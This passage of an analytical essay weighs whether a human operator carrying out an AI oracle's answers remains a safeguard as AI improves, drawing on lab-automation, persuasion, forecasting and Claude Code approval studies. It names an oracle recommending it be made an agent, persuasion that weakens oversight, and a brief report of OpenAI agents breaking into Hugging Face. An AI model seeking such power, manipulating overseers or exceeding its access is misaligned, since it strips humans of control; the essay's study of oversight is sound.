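The factory example assumes that the manager's part is mostly paperwork, but laboratory work also requires someone to handle the materials. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that came close to a pure pair of an AI that only answers and humans who carry out its answers. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. Scientists carried out the changes, counted the bacterial colonies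 and sent back the results. Apart from clarifying questions, they gave the model no guidance.

In five rounds they tested 44 ways of joining the DNA, and in a separate round 13 ways of getting it into the bacteria. The best of each, used together, produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Better answers made each human action more productive, though not faster. The most effective change, which alone gave a 36-fold improvement, was to spin the cells to the bottom of the tube, take out half the liquid and mix them again before adding the DNA, all at 4°C.

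An oracle and its operator can together become more powerful as the oracle becomes more capable, even if the operator does no more in a day than before. If one harmful instruction can do as much damage as dozens used to, limiting the number of instructions gives less protection.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which machines did most of the manual work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The best mixture cut the cost by 40%. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith, Wong and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The table uses the lower count.

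| | People carried out the tests | Machines carried out the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests per round | about 9 | about 4,900 |
| Time per round | 1 to 2 days | about a month on average |
| Tests per day | 4 to 9 | about 160 |
| What people did | the experiments | supplies, loading and improvements to the process |

The automated laboratory ran roughly 18 to 37 times as many tests a day as Red Queen Bio's scientists did. The comparison is loose, because the experiments were different and the scientists weren't trying to run as many as possible. Still, the difference is not far from the fiftyfold one in the hypothetical factory, and a more capable model wouldn't eliminate it as long as people did the pipetting.

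However, the automated rounds took longer, partly because staff improved the supplies and the process between rounds. The laboratory gained its speed by doing thousands of things at once, and people still had weeks to look at one set of results before the next arrived. Those weeks are valuable if the concern is a plan that unfolds over many steps.

The staff had little opportunity to check individual tests. A program confirmed that the machines could carry out each design, and people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. Each plate held 78 different mixtures. A technician can therefore help run thousands of experiments without reading any of them, and people may still do the physical work long after they have stopped providing a check on the experiments.

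### Robots

In the Red Queen Bio project, a robot also ran one of GPT-5's procedures from a plain-English description. It reproduced 89% of the improvement people had got, but produced about a tenth as many colonies.

Robots have improved quickly since. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reports that a humanoid robot using Google's models sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with 96% success. Google didn't disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line. If 96% is the success rate per bracket and the robot handles one a minute, it fails on about 19 in an eight-hour shift.

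General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced each task five times, then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, using its notes and code from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to the robot, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

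The Chinese technology site 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF in which a real two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models still think slowly between commands and may be less reliable than established robot software, though its author expects people to overcome both problems.

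Better robots could widen or narrow the difference in pace between the agent and the pair. An agent that has to hire people for physical work is now almost as slow as the pair. If the agent got robots and sped up while the manager kept using human labor, the difference would grow, and the pair would become safer by comparison. The difference would shrink only if the manager also got robots and sent them instructions in large batches.

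### More persuasive answers

An oracle can lower d by persuading the manager that a harmful plan is harmless, or lower r by persuading the manager that the harm is justified. The best evidence on whether more capable AIs are more persuasive comes from research on political persuasion.

In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the large models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which even modest models now do.

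A second study from the same year, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in conversations, instead of single messages, with about 77,000 people in Britain. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. But training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The most successful method was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

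This evidence suggests that an oracle won't persuade its operator merely because it is larger. Developers would have to train it to persuade, which they might do unintentionally, for instance by rewarding answers that users approve of. But the studies measured opinions, such as shifts of a few points on a scale about immigration, and didn't test whether people could be persuaded to do something harmful.

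Persuasion that only makes the manager less likely to refuse also matters less when detection is poor. With the first oracle, halving r from 0.9 to 0.45 would raise the share of harmful plans that go ahead from 28% to 64%. With the better oracle, the same change would raise it from 73% to 87%, because the manager already misses most harmful plans. Even a manager who refused every harmful plan they detected (r = 1) would then stop only three more in every hundred.

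### Whether people still improve the result

In chess, the human half of a human-computer team has contributed less as programs have improved. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces this through the history of "advanced chess", in which each player is a human with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, people who weren't grandmasters let the program do most of the playing, and won by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

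In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found a similar reversal. On average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the human was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI systems, but since the pattern depends on which of the two is better, newer systems have probably increased the number of tasks where adding a person makes the result worse.

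A small calculation makes the reversal less surprising. Suppose the manager and the oracle each estimate what a repair will cost, and their errors are independent and don't lean either way. If V is the average squared error of each, the error of the midpoint between their estimates is:

**V of the midpoint = (V of the manager + V of the oracle) ÷ 4**

The midpoint is better than the oracle's own estimate only while the oracle's V is more than a third of the manager's. If the manager's V is 90 and the oracle's is 60, the midpoint has a V of 37.5, which is lower than either. If the oracle's V falls to 10, the midpoint's V is 25, so averaging in the manager's estimate makes the result worse even though the manager is as good at estimating as before. The manager would still help a little by giving their own estimate a weight of one tenth, which brings the combined V to 9. People can therefore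 make the result worse if they keep giving their own estimates the same weight after the AI has become better than them.

The best forecasting bots have only recently become about as accurate as professional human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier. Metaculus had the teams compete, so the result doesn't show how well they would do together. Two equally skilled forecasters can still improve their accuracy by combining their forecasts if they make different mistakes.

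Detecting a bad plan can require a forecast, such as whether a sealant will leak in twenty years. A manager who is much worse at forecasting than the oracle will stop many good plans for each bad one. In the Red Queen Bio project, GPT-5 proposed handling cells in a way that scientists generally avoid because they think of the cells as fragile. An operator who vetoed whatever looked wrong might well have vetoed this change, which turned out to be the most effective one.

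But chess and forecasting test only skill. Any legal way of winning at chess is acceptable, so a weaker player has nothing to add to the program's choice of move. The manager, however, knows what the owners and the neighbours would never agree to, and can object to a plan on those grounds without being able to devise a better one. Where the harm is plain from reading the plan, d could stay high however capable the oracle becomes. It is likely to fall most where the harm depends on chemistry or distant consequences that the manager can't work out.

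### Checks that get better too

A better AI can also help the person who checks its work. Optimists hope the AI will point out problems for people to fix, as happened in the Ginkgo project. GPT-5 wrote readable laboratory notes that recorded its analysis and any surprising results. Early notes included criticism of how much supposedly identical mixtures differed, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average on some plates. Staff changed several of the stock solutions, and the spread on a typical plate fell to 17%.

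The manager could also have a second AI check each plan. Suppose it blocks 60 of every 100 harmful plans, and the manager catches the same share of the rest as before. The manager and the better oracle would then let through 29 of every 100 harmful plans instead of 73. But the owners could attach the same checker to the agent, which would then carry out 40 of every 100 harmful plans instead of all of them. Both arrangements would be much safer, but the manager and oracle would still do 0.37 times as much harm per day as the agent.

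The ratio improves only if the checker helps the manager notice more dangers. If its explanations raised d from 0.3 to 0.6 for the plans it doesn't block, the pair would do 0.23 times as much harm as an agent with the same checker. The gain would be smaller if the checker were a copy of the oracle, since it might miss the same dangers and give the manager the same mistaken reasons for confidence.

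Formal proofs are another check that improves as AI becomes more capable, and automated laboratories can similarly improve small trials. Testing 300 pumps without a leak rules out leak rates above about 1%. If the number of successful trials matched the number of mixtures Ginkgo's laboratory ran, they would rule out failure rates above about 0.01%. But this works only for harm that appears during the trial. Ginkgo's mixtures had to incubate for about 20 hours, and running more machines for an afternoon would not show whether a pump seal fails in its tenth year.

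Physical work and institutions will also stay slow for some time. A three-month wait for a permit delays the agent as much as it delays the human and AI pair, so slow institutions, like AI checkers, mostly make both safer without making the human more important. They make the pair safer relative to the agent only if the agent can get round them, for example by acting before anyone asks for a permit.

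### Gradual decline or sudden drop

The protection could fade slowly enough for people to adjust, or it could last for years and then fail. The evidence doesn't fit a single pattern. Persuasiveness rises slowly with a model's size and more sharply with the right training. People's contribution to human-computer chess teams declined over about a decade before it turned negative. The professional forecasters lost a 20-point lead within a year.

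Robots have improved most abruptly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25%. Over the next three months, it rose to 43%. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and three months is a short period for projecting a trend.

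Most plausibly, there are many thresholds, one for each kind of task, and average detection across them declines fairly smoothly. Suppose the manager detects 80% of harmful plans of the kinds where the oracle hasn't yet overtaken the manager, and 10% of the others. If harmful plans are spread evenly across kinds, average detection falls to 30%, the rate in the second worked case, when the oracle is ahead on about 71% of the kinds. This is a guess, because none of these studies hid harmful plans among good ones and counted how many the operators caught as the AI improved.

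If it is roughly right, an average of 0.3 would mislead the owners. The manager would check staffing and deliveries as well as before, but would be nearly useless on sealants and solvents. Harmful plans are probably also concentrated in the manager's worst subjects, because the oracle's mistakes there are the hardest to notice and correct. In those subjects, even a manager who refuses nine in ten of the dangers they recognise would let 91 of every 100 harmful plans go ahead.

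## Whether the human step will be kept

If a manager catches only one dangerous sealant plan in ten, the factory's owners may let the manager go because the manager adds little safety. They might also do so because the manager reduces output too much, even though the manager still prevents a great deal of harm. Evidence for one of these reasons is often not evidence for the other.

In the case with the better oracle, the manager prevents $63,500 of damage a day, but the pair carries out only 500 plans a day, half as many as the agent. If each plan earns $200, the agent's extra 500 plans bring in $100,000 a day. The owners would then gain $36,500 a day by removing the manager, even though the manager makes the factory much safer. Removing the manager would lose them money only if each plan earned less than $127.

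### People want results

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep pushing people to remove the human step. People want advice for the results it brings. A driver wants to arrive without having to drive, and an investor wants a profit, which a tip can't deliver if the share is worth buying for only a few microseconds. As the AI improves, the human becomes the slowest part of the job (Amdahl's law again) and eventually the least accurate. An owner might even accept an AI that is worse than the human in most respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

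Gwern uses flying as an example of human inaccuracy, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents and it is unclear whether human pilots make flights safer overall. This is weak evidence against pilots, because accident figures don't include the accidents that pilots prevent. The example of military drones is more worrying, because it shows how a human step can lose its value long before anyone officially removes it. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that pressure of work was leading the ones it had to give approval without real scrutiny.

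Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents. But he argues that the pressure to adopt them never goes away, so humans will keep carrying out the AI's answers only as long as something counteracts that pressure.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that an AI that can act will become better at answering questions. An agent can always choose to only answer, so with enough training it should at least match an AI that can do nothing else. It can do better when acting helps it learn.

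Suppose a pump seal fails above some temperature between 0 and 100°C, and an AI has to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree. If it can choose each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in 10 tests. If the temperatures are picked at random, it will need about a thousand.

An AI that has learned only from records of expert work may also be unsafe outside routine use. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records rarely show what happens after one. Go programs trained only on human games can mishandle sequences of moves so bad that no human would play them. A program that has played against itself has probably encountered such sequences and learned how to respond.

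These points count heavily against an AI that learns from a fixed collection of data, but less against an oracle paired with a human. An oracle could name the ten temperatures and the manager could heat the seals, much as scientists carried out GPT-5's laboratory suggestions. AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself inside a computer, and developers could likewise train an AI in simulations and then use it only to answer questions. Training it this way would make it somewhat less safe, because the Scientist AI's lack of aims was supposed to come from never training it on the results of its answers.

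YouTube shows how this can happen even when the human step is kept. Its recommender only lists videos, and a person decides what to watch. Gwern describes YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to a method that also learns from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The system now chose its suggestions partly for their effect on viewers, who still picked every video.

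### When the oracle recommends an agent

Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that an oracle might recommend removing the human even without competition. The best plan makes the most effective use of the operator's resources, such as money, energy and influence, and the AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

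The plan might not look like this to the person reading it. It could be a complicated project that copies the AI's software into another system along the way. Or it could arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice, which needs no new software.

In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that an AI told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that never stops. The reply was that telling an oracle to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. But a defender of the argument conceded that it had been shown only for a toy example, and that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

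The argument is weakest for modest requests, since the manager can cut costs by a tenth without building an agent. The operator can also refuse, as the user in Veedrac's story did. But many people already want an agent and don't need an oracle to suggest one.

### Turning a predictor into an agent on purpose

Even an oracle that only estimates probabilities is easy to convert. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio explained that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program like Tallinn's can then ask this about every available action and carry out the best one, over and over:

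**chosen action = the action with the highest P(goal and safety, given the action and the results so far)**

The invented figures below show one round at the factory, assuming that saving money and avoiding accidents are independent.

| Action | Chance of saving a tenth | Chance of no serious accident | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service the pumps every seven weeks | 60% | 80% | 48% |
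| Drop one supplier | 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| Stop servicing the pumps | 95% | 60% | 57% |

The program would stop servicing the pumps, despite a 40% chance of a serious accident. If its programmers first ruled out any action with less than a 95% chance of being safe, it would drop a supplier instead. The predictor is equally honest in both cases, so an honest predictor isn't enough to make the agent safe.

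In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors treated this kind of conversion as a danger. By April 2026 he planned to do it deliberately, because "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". His research programme would first use the predictor as a guardrail on other companies' agents, then train its own agent in a modified way. He expects to prove the same kind of guarantee for that agent as for the predictor, that it is vanishingly unlikely to do harm because of unintended goals.

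The guarantee holds only if the training meets certain conditions, and Bengio had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero, the organisation he founded, had raised about $35 million, but a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions. Wiblin also doubted the suggestion that the design might be more capable than current models, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. If the plan does work, removing the human will add much less to the risk of losing control of the AI. It will still add to the risk of misuse, because an owner with a bad goal will no longer need a manager who might refuse.

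### What users give up and what they keep

People are already giving up some kinds of approval. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval about twice as often as new users. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. But few of the interruptions are clearly about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%).

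Anthropic has since changed the default itself. In March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most plans would use this mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. The check blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

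Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that users had come to approve commands out of habit. They approved 97% of them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command.

| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
| --- | --- |
| The tester | 143 (13.6%) |
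| The automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

Adding a human to the automated check would have caught only six more commands. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run longer. But its data from real use is consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

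This is good evidence that a human adds little safety by approving one command after another. We can infer much less from it about someone who reads a whole plan, as the plant manager does. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Many probably just wanted something different, but they were clearly reading the plans.

Users also still do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions.

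The shift from chatbots to agents is less advanced outside software companies. At organisations other than OpenAI, the share of active ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). At OpenAI, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that employees got from the two products. That figure exaggerates the shift, because an agent writes far more per request than a chatbot. But the shift isn't limited to programmers, since OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now gets more than 85% of their AI output from Codex.

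### People who stay because the AI still needs them

Many humans are still involved because the AI can't yet finish the job alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures for its own research. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

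The agents needed more help on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These people may notice something dangerous while helping, but their employer keeps them there to get the work done. As the agents improve, the employer loses that reason to keep them, even if no one has found another way to notice danger. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

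Developers often look for safeguards that don't involve the user. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers building agents. Seven described limiting an agent's autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise its actions. One agent, for example, asked the user before running a function that deletes things. Twice as many developers described automatic checks on the agent's work, often by another AI model.

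The developers had to weigh safeguards of any kind against other goals. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering effort, 12 a loss of performance or usefulness, and nine a lack of time. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. The count of seven may understate how common confirmation is, because each developer analysed the safeguards for only one risk, and all of them worked for the same company.

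Expert bodies have also moved away from having a human approve every step. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, because some decisions come too fast, human errors can compound the AI's, and people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It recommends that humans make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and that agents that have proved reliable need fewer approvals. The plant manager might then read the plan for the solvent store but not the one for the canteen.

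### A line that people could enforce

Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, thinks that the argument from competition actually favours oracles. He assumes that somebody has already built an oracle that gives honest answers, and offers five reasons for stopping there:

- If the oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger one, or how to design a safe agent.
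- Every safe design will face competition from a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to agree on a limit eventually and might as well do it at oracles.
- A rogue employee could easily remove the restraints from a careful agent, while turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work.
- Inspectors have some chance of enforcing a rule that advanced AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen.
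- The arrangement may only need to last until better ideas replace it. Byrnes hates this argument, which he calls an excuse for recklessness, but sees some truth in it.

In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying the post has some errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking, so readers have to judge the reasons without relying on his support.

The point about competition holds up well. An agent that asks permission or avoids large side effects will also lose to one that doesn't, so people who reject oracles as uncompetitive should reject most safe agents too. The argument that a technical barrier separates oracles from agents is weaker, because companies now sell the same model as both a chatbot and an agent, and the two differ mostly in the software around the model.

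Readers of the post doubted that the rule about pixels would work. One pointed out that humans can technically remain in the loop without making much difference, and that a manager who simply obeyed the AI would satisfy the rule. The same reader expected a company that had improved its AI step by step to insist that the next step was still ordinary automation. Byrnes wanted to allow ordinary automation but admitted that he didn't know exactly where to draw the line. He also conceded that if no such agreement is possible, it doesn't matter which one would be easier.

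### Laws that require a human

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. None of this requires a person to approve every action beforehand. An agent with an attentive supervisor and a stop button might therefore comply even if it had replaced the plant manager.

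The supervisor also has to stay attentive. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that official frameworks include little on whether people can realistically do the oversight required of them. They recommend deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotating the overseers, and routines that maintain people's skills. All of these reduce output, so owners under competitive pressure may skip them unless a regulator checks.

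Legal duties influence developers. Eleven of the 35 developers at IBM gave compliance as a reason for dealing with a risk, and Lee and colleagues name the AI Act among the laws that prompted them. But a company can keep a human mainly to take the blame. One developer called the agent "just a tool for the office worker", which would make the worker at fault if it works badly. Another thought nobody should lose their job over an agent's mistake. A human who is there mainly to take the blame may satisfy the law while adding almost no safety.

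Liability works differently, because it changes what the owners gain by removing the manager. In the example at the start of this section, the owners kept the manager if a plan earned less than $127, assuming they paid for all the damage. If neighbours and customers bear half the damage, that threshold falls to $63.50. Owners whose plans earn $100 each would then remove the manager, whom they would have kept if they were fully liable. Even full liability can't make owners bear all the damage from a catastrophe that would bankrupt them many times over, since they can't pay more than they have.

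Companies sometimes accept delays without a court or regulator forcing them to. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power for that model fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A rule that keeps a human in one kind of system may similarly push work towards systems that the rule doesn't cover.

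Armies have even less reason to wait for human approval if their enemies don't. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, but no treaty requires a human to approve an attack.
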